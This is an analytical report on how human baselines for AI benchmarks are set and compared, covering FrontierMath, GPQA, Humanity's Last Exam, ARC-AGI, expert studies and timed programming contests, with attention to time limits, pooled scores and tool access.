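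The same calculation explains the pooled 52%. Given which problems o4-mini solved, the teams together must have solved all four Tier 1 problems, two of the three in Tier 2, and two of the sixteen in Tier 3. No team solved the other 14 Tier 3 problems, which are research-level. The 4.5-hour limit was least adequate for these problems, and giving teams more time on them would be most informative.

Projecting from the contest to the full benchmark gives reweighted scores of 30% for the average team, 37% for o4-mini and 52% for the teams pooled together. o4-mini scored 19% when measured directly on the full benchmark, so comparing that result with the average team's projected 30% would wrongly suggest that people were ahead. If the projection exaggerated the human scores as much as it exaggerated the model's, the human range of 30% to 52% would fall to about 15% to 27%. That correction is crude,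 but it shows how uncertain the human baseline is.

### Model scores since the contest

When Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, leading models solved less than 2% of it. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the hardest problems to resist AI for several years, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Problem writers were similarly confident. One recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) a feeling that models would not get past 5% for years. Models reached 10% to 25% within months.

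Some early scores depended heavily on who ran the test. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that OpenAI reported 32% for its o3-mini model in early 2025, while Epoch AI measured 11%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the gap: OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or more inference compute, or the difference may come from the problems, since OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 and Epoch AI a later set of 290.

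In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems. According to 量子位, most of the problem writers were professors and postdocs, who each did a few weeks of research in their own area and turned the result into a problem with an answer that a computer can check. At first, models had solved only three of the problems across all their attempts, and they did so by relying on correct assumptions that they had not justified. The scorer checks only the final answer, so a correct guess scores the same as a proof. The teams at MIT were scored the same way.

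| Date | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | o4-mini | 19% | – |
| July 2025 | Best model at the launch of Tier 4 | – | about 5% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | – | 13% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% |
| First half of 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% |
| Mid-2026, corrected problems | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% |
| September 2026, corrected problems | GPT-6 Astra | – | 97.6% |

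The October score comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and the scores for GPT-5.4 Pro come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The Tier 4 scores for the last two models are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, though 量子位 gives Fable 5 90.2%, which differs from OpenAI's figure by one problem.

The table exaggerates the models' progress somewhat, because the test also changed. In November 2025 Epoch AI allowed models ten times as many tokens per problem, because models were increasingly running out. In June 2026 it corrected or removed the 42% of problems in which it had found errors, which raised every model's score. But neither change could account for most of the rise from about 5% to nearly 98% on Tier 4 in fourteen months.

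After the correction, Tier 4 has 43 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that two are public and that scores normally cover the other 41, so 97.6% means 40 out of 41. GPT-6 Astra also solved the one problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. 量子位 explains that "saturated" refers to all models and attempts taken together. This pooled score of 100% is the same statistic as the human 35%, but it is based on many more attempts. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote that last problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

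OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems, which could give its models an unfair advantage. Of the 48 non-public problems in the original Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 with their solutions, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the others. On Tiers 1–3, it solved 52% of the problems for which OpenAI had solutions and 42% of the rest. Neither difference is statistically significant. Access is an even weaker explanation for Astra's score, because Astra missed only one problem in 41 and so must have solved nearly all of those that OpenAI had not seen.

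### The forecast for the end of 2025

When Epoch AI published the contest results, it predicted that models would probably "unambiguously exceed" the human baseline of 30% to 50% by the end of 2025. Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% in November, within that range, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 may have done better in December. The first score in the table to match the upper figure of 50% is from 2026. So the forecast was right about the average team's reweighted score, but the evidence for 2025 doesn't show any single model passing the pooled one.

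The forecast looks better if results are pooled for both the models and the teams. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025) reported that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once by a model, compared with the teams' reweighted pooled score of 52%. But the models had made far more attempts than the teams, and the 52% relies on the reweighting method that had exaggerated o4-mini's score. If it exaggerated the human scores by as much, models had passed the whole human range before the end of the year.

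Errors in the answer key make the comparison even harder and may have lowered both the human and AI scores. In that October analysis, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be cautious, but it eventually found errors in 42%.

### What people could do with more time

We found no later human baseline for FrontierMath that gave people more time or included specialists in every field. Epoch AI's list of its work on AI and mathematics, *AI in math*, includes new benchmarks and model evaluations between October 2025 and September 2026, but no second contest. The 4.5-hour contest in March 2025 is still the best evidence of human performance on Tiers 1–3.

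Tier 4 has no human baseline of this kind, as all the contest problems came from Tiers 1–3. Astra's 97.6% can't be called superhuman in the strict sense, because there is no best individual score to compare it with. A single mathematician is very unlikely to match it in a week, since Epoch AI says that Tier 4 problems can take experts weeks and come from many fields.

As a group, however, people have already solved these problems. Each problem's author worked out the answer, so the authors' pooled score is close to 100%, apart from any mistakes that survived the correction. They had an advantage over test-takers because an author can start from a result and design a question around it. A fairer test would give each problem to another specialist in the same field, with several weeks to solve it. At three weeks each, the 41 problems would take more than two years of expert work, compared with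 the 180 hours that the MIT contest used.

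## Expert question sets: who answered, with what tools, for how long

Every team in the MIT contest faced the same 23 problems. In many other comparisons, specialists answer questions from their own field and researchers combine the results into one score. The best-known example is GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), which David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. It consists of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four answer choices.

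### GPQA: experts, non-experts and the web

Rein's team recruited 61 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork. They had PhDs or were studying for one, and earned about $95 an hour on average. One specialist wrote each question, and two others from the same field tried to answer it. Then three people with similar training in a different field tried. These "non-experts" could search the web freely and, according to the benchmark-tracking site Steel.dev, spent at least 30 minutes on each question.

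Those who answered the questions earned bonuses for correct answers. The question writers earned more when specialists succeeded and non-experts failed, so they had a reason to write questions that separate the two groups. The gap between the groups' scores would probably be smaller on ordinary exam questions.

Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports that the experts scored 65% and the non-experts 34%. Random guessing gives 25%. Someone who knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest has an expected score of *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. By this formula, the experts knew about 53% of the answers and the non-experts about 12%.

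Even with long web searches, the non-experts therefore scored only nine points above chance. Some of those points may not have come from searching, because a chemist can rule out some wrong answers in biology without looking anything up. No group worked offline, so we can't separate the two effects. We also don't know how the non-experts would have scored with more time. Someone with a free week could work through a textbook chapter and its exercises instead of searching for an answer for half an hour.

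After answering, the experts saw the question writer's explanation, and some admitted that they had made a clear mistake. Discounting those mistakes raises their score to 74%, according to LabIndex, an unsigned index of benchmarks. This suggests that experts accept about three-quarters of the official answers once they have seen the reasoning, which helps in judging the questions. The higher score is less useful as a human baseline, because recognising an error after reading the solution is much easier than avoiding it. An expert with more time might have caught some of these mistakes unaided, but the study did not test this.

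Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. According to Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, these are questions that the experts answered correctly and at most one of the three non-experts did. The 65% expert accuracy and 34% non-expert accuracy come from the larger collection, although Artificial Analysis attributes them to Diamond. Under this selection rule, the non-experts' average on Diamond can't exceed 33%.

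| Who answered | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts with web access | Larger collection | 34% |
| Experts | Larger collection | 65% |
| Experts, discounting admitted mistakes | Larger collection | 74% |
| The same study's experts | Diamond | 81.3% |
| New experts recruited by OpenAI, 2024 | Diamond | about 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Diamond | 96.3% |

The two expert scores on Diamond differ because Rein's team chose questions that its own experts had mostly answered correctly, including some they got right by luck. Those experts still scored below 100%, presumably because the selection rule tolerated a mistake that an expert later admitted. The experts whom OpenAI recruited had no part in choosing the questions, so their 70% is the better estimate of what a specialist scores on this subset.

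GPT-6 Astra scores well above both figures. LabIndex cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the Diamond questions may be invalid, so the benchmark has little room left to measure improvement. The model clearly beats the average specialist who works alone for a limited time. It is harder to establish whether the model is superhuman in the strict sense, because each specialist answered only some of the questions and nobody has a best individual score for the whole set.

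### The "90%" for Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions and covers far more subjects than GPQA. Many articles report that human experts score about 90% on it, but no one seems to have measured this.

The exam's paper in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), contrasts models with "the expert human frontier" but reports scores only for models. An early source for the 90% human score is Bronsdon (2025), *Why AI Still Score Low on Humanity's Last Exam*, an article on the website of Galileo, which sells software for evaluating AI. Bronsdon credits the figure to "the benchmark's research findings". The article is unreliable in other ways: it attributes the score to graduate students in one place and experts in another, and it puts leading models below 30% in one passage and above 80% in the next.

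Other sources then repeated the number. IntuitionLabs' *AI Benchmark Explained* gives "around 90%" for subject experts and cites Galileo's website. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) puts experts at around 90% "in their respective domains" but cites no source. By February 2026 the figure had reached the research literature, where *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on a scientific reasoning method, puts the experts' average above 90%. A second IntuitionLabs page, however, notes that the exam's creators did not directly measure an overall human score.

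The closest thing to a human test was an audit before the exam's release, in which students from leading American universities fully solved a sample of 200 questions. The organisers used the results to remove or revise questions, then repeated the audit with another 200. When a student flagged an error, the organisers, the question's author and the auditors discussed it until they agreed. This process gave an estimated "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4%.

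The students' unaided score could have been much lower than the 85% we get by subtracting 15.4% from 100%, because a student who answered wrongly and then accepted the official answer would not count as disagreeing. But the audit makes 90% hard to believe, since someone who always gave the experts' final answer would score only about 85%. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) supports this doubt with an independent check that found faulty reference answers to 16 of 99 physics questions.

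The models' scores at launch, such as GPT-4o's 2.7%, were low partly because the organisers had removed questions that leading models could answer, as the *Nature* paper acknowledges. The organisers did not remove questions that people could answer, so comparing these scores with any human score would exaggerate the gap. Scores have since risen, and Live Science gives 48.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026.

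### Why one person can't be the baseline

The exam's questions range from the pronunciation of Biblical Hebrew to the anatomy of hummingbirds. Chemistry makes up 7% of the exam, so a chemist who correctly answered 90% of the chemistry questions and 5% of the rest would score about 11%. Mathematics makes up 41%, so a mathematician who correctly answered 90% of the mathematics questions and 5% of the rest would score about 40%, but no mathematician knows every branch of mathematics that well.

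A model can outscore both a chemist and a mathematician on an exam covering many subjects without knowing as much chemistry as the chemist or as much mathematics as the mathematician. If the comparison group consisted of individuals who each sat the whole exam, the model's total would be superhuman by the strict definition. That would be true of its breadth, but not very interesting, since a search engine also covers more subjects than any scholar. People usually want to know whether the model is better than a chemist at chemistry.

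To answer that, researchers would have to give each question to specialists in its subject and compare the results subject by subject. They could still combine the specialists' scores into one number, as GPQA does, but no individual would have achieved that score, which is what someone might get if they were a typical specialist in every subject.

*BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading AI benchmarks, gives full marks for reporting human performance only if a benchmark states a human score and explains how its creators measured it. It makes an exception when people cannot complete the task. No one person could complete Humanity's Last Exam, but almost every sound question in it has someone who can answer it, so it is unclear whether the exception applies.

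A proper baseline would be expensive but feasible. If two specialists each spent an hour on every one of the 2,500 questions, the work would take 5,000 hours and cost $475,000 at the rate GPQA paid. That is slightly less than the $500,000 in prizes that the exam's organisers offered for good questions. An hour may be too short for many of the questions, and finding two specialists for some of them would be difficult. Even so, testing specialists on a random sample of a few hundred questions would provide far better evidence than the number people now cite.

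### Two human scores from the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are designed to avoid the need for specialist knowledge, so their human panels consist of members of the public. In ARC-AGI-2, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in 2025, a test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

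In the foundation's human study, the average test-taker solved 60% of the puzzles they tried, and each puzzle in the benchmark was solved by at least two people. These results are often quoted separately, as "humans score 60%" and "humans score 100%".

Both figures are correct. If ten people try a puzzle and each has a 60% chance of solving it, the chance that at least two succeed is 99.8%. With five people it is 91%. The foundation also kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved, so the 100% follows from how it chose the puzzles. The 100% figure means that people can solve every puzzle, which is what the foundation wanted to know, but it does not measure how well any one person performs.

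Whether a model appears to outperform people can depend on which human score a writer compares it with. Live Science reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, which is 25 points above the average person's score and 15 points below the pooled human score. Neither comparison shows whether the model beat the best individual, who may well have scored above 85%.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. Its human reference is the number of actions people take when they play each game for the first time, and a model's score depends on how efficiently it finishes by comparison. At launch, the foundation used the second-best first-time player as the reference and squared the ratio of that player's actions to the model's, so a model that took twice as many actions to finish a level scored 25% on it.

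By the same rule, an ordinary player who eventually finishes every level would score below 100%. The foundation's statement that people can solve all the games is about completion, whereas the models' percentages measure efficiency and also vary greatly with the harness. A model that scores 50% has not necessarily failed half of the levels, and it may have done better than many of the people on the panel.

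Using the second-best player as the reference instead of the best keeps one lucky run from setting the standard. The reference is still demanding, and becomes more so as more people play.

### Experts without their usual tools

GPQA let its non-experts use the web, but other studies have denied experts tools they use every day. In one such study, in 2025, Microsoft tested MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system built around OpenAI's o3, on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system received a short description of the patient, asked questions, ordered tests and gave a diagnosis. It was right in 80% of cases, while 21 practising physicians averaged 20%.

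The physicians were generalists, although cases like these would normally go to specialists. They also worked without colleagues, textbooks or AI tools. Microsoft acknowledged these restrictions but said they allowed a fair comparison with what people can do unaided.

Denying the physicians outside help is reasonable if the aim is to compare what physicians and models know without looking anything up. But MAI-DxO has the model play several doctors who discuss the case, which provided a kind of consultation that the physicians were not allowed. A generalist who suspects a rare disease would also normally look it up or refer the patient. Full web access could have let the physicians find the answers, because the journal had published the cases with their diagnoses. Giving them medical reference books and a specialist to consult would have avoided that problem.

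The result is therefore good evidence that the system answers questions about rare diseases better than a generalist working from memory. But a hospital can't tell from it whether the system would outperform its own staff, who can ask each other for help.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) compared models with people who had taken an online course on transporting dangerous goods. The people averaged 88.4% on a closed-book test, before adjustments. People in this trade would normally consult the code, and the paper warns that their accuracy at work should be considerably higher. It defends the comparison because the models also had to answer from memory.

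The same rule can still affect models and people differently. A model may have absorbed much of the code in training, whereas people in the trade have little reason to memorise a document they keep at hand. The test also favoured the people in one way, because they answered immediately after studying the material. They ranged from beginners to experienced practitioners, and the researchers did not know how many were in each group. So 88.4% could be too high or too low an estimate of what a practitioner remembers on an ordinary working day.

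Even a single human score can mix several conditions. *PhysElite* (2026), a set of olympiad-level physics problems, reports that students answered 48.5% correctly. Some of those answers came from records of students' first attempts during training. The rest came from fifteen other students who worked without books, with a standard calculator and a limit of 45 minutes per problem. Readers can't tell from the combined figure how well students perform in 45 minutes or with more time.

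### Accountants and tasks built to make models fail

In October 2026 Mercor, a company that sells evaluation services and expert-made data to AI developers, published a comparison using tasks closer to office work than exam questions are. Barton (2026) reports in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* that Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants with an average of five and a half years' experience. Each worked through four scenarios in which a company closes its books at the end of the month. They had to find the right numbers in the company's files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

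The accountants averaged about 37%, with scores ranging from zero to about 90%, and most attempts took between 30 and 180 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but dropped the idea because the model already got everything right on its own, so there was no improvement to measure.

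Opus 5 was superhuman on these tasks in the strict sense, because it beat the best of 12 named professionals, who had worked for much longer. The result does not depend on Mercor picking the model's best attempt, since all its attempts were perfect, or on testing people outside their field, since the accountants were working in their own profession.

It is unclear how far the result extends beyond the four tasks. Mercor adapted them from a benchmark whose creators designed the tasks to make models fail. The creators added requirements that were realistic but easy to miss, and overlooking one number could make many later results wrong. They expected a junior accountant to score only 30% and a mid-level one 55%. The 37% was therefore close to their prediction, and a low score does not mean the accountants would do badly at their jobs.

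Barton adds that the accountants had no colleagues to ask and didn't already know the company. Some benchmark tasks now take several experts tens of hours to build, and he doubts that one person could complete such tasks without similar time and help. The same concern applies to the accountants, because a second person checking the figures, or the same person returning to them the next morning, might have caught a missed number that lost most of the marks. The study is strong evidence of how one accountant performs in a single sitting, but only weak evidence of how an accounting department would perform.

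Extra time might have closed the gap in accuracy, but the cost comparison is less sensitive to it. Mercor calculated that each requirement met cost $10.35 for the accountants and $0.21 for Opus 5, a factor of 49. Much of that factor comes from the accountants' low scores. If they had met every requirement in the same time, each would have cost about $3.80, still 18 times the model's cost. If meeting every requirement had taken them three times as long, their cost would have been more than 50 times the model's.

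Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that its benchmarks are informative and that building them requires human experts. It does not obviously gain from finding that a model has already solved its tasks. Barton also states the main limitations plainly, including that the tasks tested the skills models are best at.

### Experts answering their own questions

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, August 2026) reached the opposite result. Its 413 questions were written by 47 professionals in finance, marketing, business and product management, who drew on cases they had worked on. Each question describes a business decision in a European country in about 200 words and asks for a long answer. Experts solved 92.4% of the questions they attempted, while the best of six models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the full set.

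Two professionals from the relevant field graded each answer without knowing who or what had produced it. They scored it from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as reasoning and knowledge of local rules, and checked it against a list of 5 to 10 points that the question's author considered essential. An answer counted as solving the question if it averaged at least 3 across the five qualities and covered at least 60% of the essential points. Arnal and colleagues chose these thresholds themselves and consider them generous.

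The grading took over 4,000 hours and was more thorough than in most such studies. But only 33 of the 413 questions have a human answer, and the expert who wrote each answer had also written the question and its checklist. This is a weakness because the experts knew what the graders would be looking for.

The detailed scores suggest that having written the checklist helped the experts. They met 94.9% of its points, while Fable 5 met 61.9%. On the five general qualities, where knowing the checklist helps less, the experts averaged 4.33 and Fable 5 averaged 4.14. On 32 questions with expert-written answers, the model averaged 4.15. The experts were ahead on both measures, but most of their lead came from the checklist.

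The way Arnal and colleagues selected questions widened the gap further. Before accepting a question, they had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, answer it and a second model grade the answer. If Haiku met more than 60% of the checklist on average, the question's author had to rewrite the question, the checklist or both. This took about 30 attempts per question. An author could pass the filter by adding points that models tend to leave out, and could then include those points in the reference answer. The filter's 60% cutoff was also the pass mark, so many of the AI models' answers were likely to score close to it. Fable 5 averaged 61.9%, so a slightly different pass mark could have changed its result considerably while hardly affecting the experts'.

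Some evidence does not depend on the threshold. Graders ranked the expert's answer above all six models' answers in 74% of rankings, and Arnal and colleagues report that the preference for experts was statistically significant despite the small sample. However, the graders also filled in the checklist, and their rankings agreed fairly closely with their checklist scores, so the preference is not independent of what the question's author had decided was important.

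| | Barton | Arnal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 12 accountants who had not seen the tasks | The authors of the questions |
| Tasks with human answers | 4 | 33 |
| Human score | 37% on average | 92.4% |
| Best model's score | 100% | 56.9%, on all 413 questions |
| What counts as success | Correct figures in a table | Graders' scores and the author's checklist |

The two studies differ in subject and in how clearly an answer can be right or wrong, and both differences could matter. But the participants' familiarity with the tasks would be enough on its own to push the results in opposite directions. Mercor's accountants were given complicated tasks that other people had spent many hours preparing. The professionals in *EuroExec* wrote about cases they had lived through, with a marking scheme of their own. If Mercor's task authors had solved their own tasks and the *EuroExec*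 professionals had answered one another's questions, the accounting score would almost certainly have been higher and the executive score lower.

Arnal and colleagues could have tested this by giving some questions to a second professional from the same field. Until someone does, the 92.4% is best read as the score of an expert who already knows the case and has had years to think about it. A company that has such an expert should probably ask them before asking a model. If it has to hire a consultant who is new to the problem, the study doesn't show whether the consultant or the model would give the better answer.

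### Similar scores on different questions

*ARFBench* (Xie, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) found that a model and an expert with similar scores are not always interchangeable. The benchmark has 750 multiple-choice questions about real software failures at Datadog, a company that monitors computer systems. The questions come with graphs or tables of measurements, such as error counts over time, and ask whether something unusual happened, when it started, or whether two measurements are related.

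OpenAI's GPT-5, the best existing model in the study, answered 62.7% of the questions correctly. Xie and colleagues calculated that 87.2% were answered correctly by either a leading model or a human expert, so the experts must have been right on many questions that the model got wrong.

Suppose a model and an expert each answer 63 of 100 questions correctly. If they answer the same 63 correctly, their pooled score is 63%, and consulting both gains nothing. If they overlap on only 26, the minimum possible, the pooled score is 100%. An overlap of 39, roughly what we would expect if the expert's successes were independent of the model's, gives 87%, close to the figure in *ARFBench*. In the MIT contest, by contrast, human teams had solved every problem that o4-mini solved.

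Xie and colleagues call the 87.2% a "superhuman frontier", but this is a loose use of "superhuman" because no person or model achieved that score. Reaching it would require a judge who always picks the correct answer when the two disagree, and an engineer in the middle of a system failure has no such judge. Some of the gain is also luck, because two people guessing on a multiple-choice question are more likely to have the right answer between them than one person guessing alone.

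When the model and the expert give different answers, an engineer still learns that the question deserves a closer look, but not which answer is right. A test with one fixed set of answers can't show whether the expert would find the correct answer if given another hour.

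## Experiments that give people more time

To measure how much another hour helps an expert, researchers need to score people at several time limits or let them work until time is no longer the main constraint. Most of the evidence comes from programming, because a computer can score a half-finished solution as easily as a finished one.

### RE-Bench: 2, 8 and 32 hours

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own, first released RE-Bench, a benchmark of seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning engineering, in 2024. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts, about ten per task.

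On the scaled scores, the starting code gets 0 and a strong reference solution gets 1. Experts scored above zero in 82% of their attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%.

On a scale like this, a program that scores four times as high is not necessarily four times as good. Suppose the starting program takes 100 seconds and the reference solution takes 20. On a linear scale, an expert who cuts the time to 90 seconds scores 0.125, and an agent that cuts it to 60 seconds scores 0.5. The agent's score is four times the expert's, but its program takes only a third less time.

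Wijk and colleagues compared the experts with agents built on several public models. Both sides had the same total time for each task. An agent could spend its time on a single run or divide it among several shorter runs, of which only the best counted (best-of-k). With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

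However, every human attempt lasted eight hours, and the 32-hour score is the best of four separate attempts. The last comparison therefore doesn't show how well an expert would do with 32 hours to work on a task. Taking the best of four attempts can raise the success rate without anyone working longer. If four experts each have an independent 24% chance of matching the reference solution, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.76⁴, or 67%. The real increase was probably smaller, since the successes were likely concentrated on the easier tasks.

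The 32-hour result is therefore useful to an employer who can have four engineers each spend a day on a problem and keep the best solution. It is weak evidence of how well one engineer would do in four days, because that engineer could build on the first day's work but might also get stuck with a poor approach.

The agents' fourfold lead at two hours is probably larger than it would have been in a two-hour contest. All the attempts lasted eight hours, so the experts' two-hour scores must have been taken while they were planning for a much later deadline.

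The eight-hour comparison has neither problem. In it, the crossover time for 2024 agents was between two and eight hours. Those agents are now several generations old, so we can't assume the figure applies to current models.

### PaperBench: 48 hours over four weeks

OpenAI's PaperBench has a longer human baseline. An agent receives a machine-learning paper and has to reproduce its results by writing its own code, without seeing the original. The benchmark uses 20 papers from a 2024 conference. For each paper, the benchmark's creators worked with one of the paper's authors to write a detailed list of requirements, and a model grades each attempt against it. The agent never sees this list, whereas agents in RE-Bench can check their own score on most tasks.

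In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) recruited eight people who had or were pursuing a PhD in machine learning. Three people independently attempted each of four papers, and the researchers matched participants with the papers they felt most confident about. Participants worked part-time for up to four weeks. After the first week, only the person with the best attempt at each paper continued.

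People's best attempts averaged 41.4% on the three papers they worked on for 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. The model led at first but gained little after the first hour, and people overtook it after 24 hours.

Unlike the 32 hours in RE-Bench, these 48 hours were the work of one person per paper, so the study shows what happens when someone keeps working. But that person was the best of three, while o1's score was an average over three runs. The 48 hours also leave out the time of the other two people, who stopped after a week. Comparing averages, or the best attempt on each side, would probably have shown a smaller gap.

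Other conditions could have biased the result in either direction. Participants could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so the human score partly reflects what people can do with AI. They could also think about the paper between sessions without recording the time. But their timesheets included the hours when experiments ran unattended, so some of the 48 hours involved no human work.

Agents have improved since then. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) describes AiScientist, a system that scored 57% and 61% in two set-ups on one of PaperBench's 20 papers. These scores aren't directly comparable with the PhDs' 41.4%, which is an average over three papers, but they suggest that a new comparison with people could end differently.

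### Anthropic's performance-engineering test

Anthropic's hiring test, in which applicants speed up a program for a simulated chip, covers more generations of models. The chip can carry out several operations at once, but the starting program does them one after another. Applicants rearrange the work to keep as many parts of the chip busy as possible, and they score better the fewer clock cycles their program takes.

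More than 1,000 applicants have taken the test since early 2024. Hume, who designed it, estimates that by May 2025 over half of them would have done better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost everyone under the original four-hour limit. Hume wrote a second version that began where Opus 4 had started to struggle, and Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best applicant on that version within two hours.

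The table combines Hume's figures with results from other people. The figures for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 come from *Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test*, a blog post about one person's experiment, and those for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 come from Paradigm.

| Who or what | Time and conditions | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours in Anthropic's harness | 2,164 |
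| Best applicant | 2 hours, with AI help | about 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours in an ordinary coding session | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours in Anthropic's harness | 1,579 |
| GPT-5.4 | About 2 hours in one session | 1,523 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in Anthropic's harness | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 hours in one run | 1,378 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours in an improved harness | 1,363 |
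| GPT-5.4 | Further hours in the same session | 1,347 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Continuing from GPT-5.4's solution | 1,280 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4 hours in one run | 999 |
| Best human solution by January 2026 | No time limit | Unpublished, but below 1,363 |

In Anthropic's harness, Opus 4.5 was superhuman at two hours but behind the untimed human record. Its crossover time was therefore more than two hours, but we can't tell how much more because Hume does not say how long the record took.

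The record is also a poor guide to what most engineers would gain from extra time. Hume says many applicants worked past the original four-hour limit because they were enjoying themselves. People who are doing well on a test are more likely to enjoy it and keep going, so the longest attempts probably came from some of the strongest applicants.

AI help also makes the human scores harder to interpret. Anthropic allowed applicants to use AI tools, and the engineer with the best two-hour result relied heavily on Claude 4. Without the model, that engineer might have needed much longer to do as well. An engineer given the same two hours with Opus 4.5 might have scored higher still.

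It is unclear whether newer models have beaten the human record. In a note quoted in *Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test*, Anthropic says only that the best human result is "substantially better" than the published model scores. The blogger concluded that 1,280 cycles did not beat the record, but nobody outside Anthropic could check this without knowing what the record is. Fable 5's result of 999 cycles is a much stronger candidate, with 27% fewer cycles than Opus 4.5's best score. Paradigm warns that such figures are single runs that others may not be able to reproduce.

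Hume's attempts to replace the test suggest that a task's familiarity matters as well as its length. The first replacement used a difficult optimisation from Hume's own work. Opus 4.5 solved it when given more time to think, probably because engineers have often written about similar problems. Hume then designed puzzles for a made-up chip with very few instructions. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle, and colleagues who knew less about the puzzles than Hume could still beat the model. People may need days to overtake a model on a familiar kind of problem, but much less time on an unfamiliar one.

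### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic also gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

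Anthropic calls the model superhuman at this kind of work, but this is a looser use of the word. The human figure is an estimate of how long people need to reach one particular speed-up, not of how far the best researcher would get in a week.

The published estimate is compatible with a crossover after two days, after several weeks, or never. If a researcher could multiply the speed by four again in every further four to eight hours, reaching 52x would take 11 to 23 hours in total. If each doubling of the speed took twice as long as the one before, it would take 68 to 136 hours. The second assumption is more realistic, because people usually find the easy improvements first, but the researcher's progress could also level off well below 52x.

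The result is still strong evidence that Mythos Preview would beat a skilled researcher who had one working day, because a longer day or a slightly better researcher would not close the gap between 4x and 52x.

Some of Anthropic's other tasks are longer. According to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the company's report on Mythos Preview says the model completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. Like a time horizon, this result does not show that the model would outscore an expert who had 40 hours.

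### The AtCoder finals of 2025 and 2026

AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests, invites twelve leading programmers to the final of each division of its annual championship. In the heuristic division, contestants write a program for an optimisation problem that no known method solves perfectly, and better solutions earn more points. A system from OpenAI, which also sponsored both finals, has competed against them since 2025.

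The 2025 heuristic final lasted ten hours. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that OpenAI's model worked without human help under the same rules as the contestants. The model led for most of the contest until the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it near the end. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) puts his final margin at about 9.5%.

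Dębiak's crossover time was thus a little under ten hours. The other eleven finalists never overtook the model, so their crossover times, if they existed, were longer than the contest. The model was near the top of the human range.

In December 2025, ALE-Agent, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, won a much larger contest, finishing ahead of all 804 human participants in a four-hour AtCoder event. This made it superhuman for that group, time budget and problem, but a single problem can suit an agent or a person unusually well. CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026) reports that ALE-Agent had placed between 8th and 53rd in earlier contests, and that its overall rating was equivalent to 66th place among active users.

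These contests last from four hours to two weeks, according to Sakana AI. Comparing the same agent's ranks in short and long contests would be an easy way to look for a crossover time, if enough strong programmers entered both.

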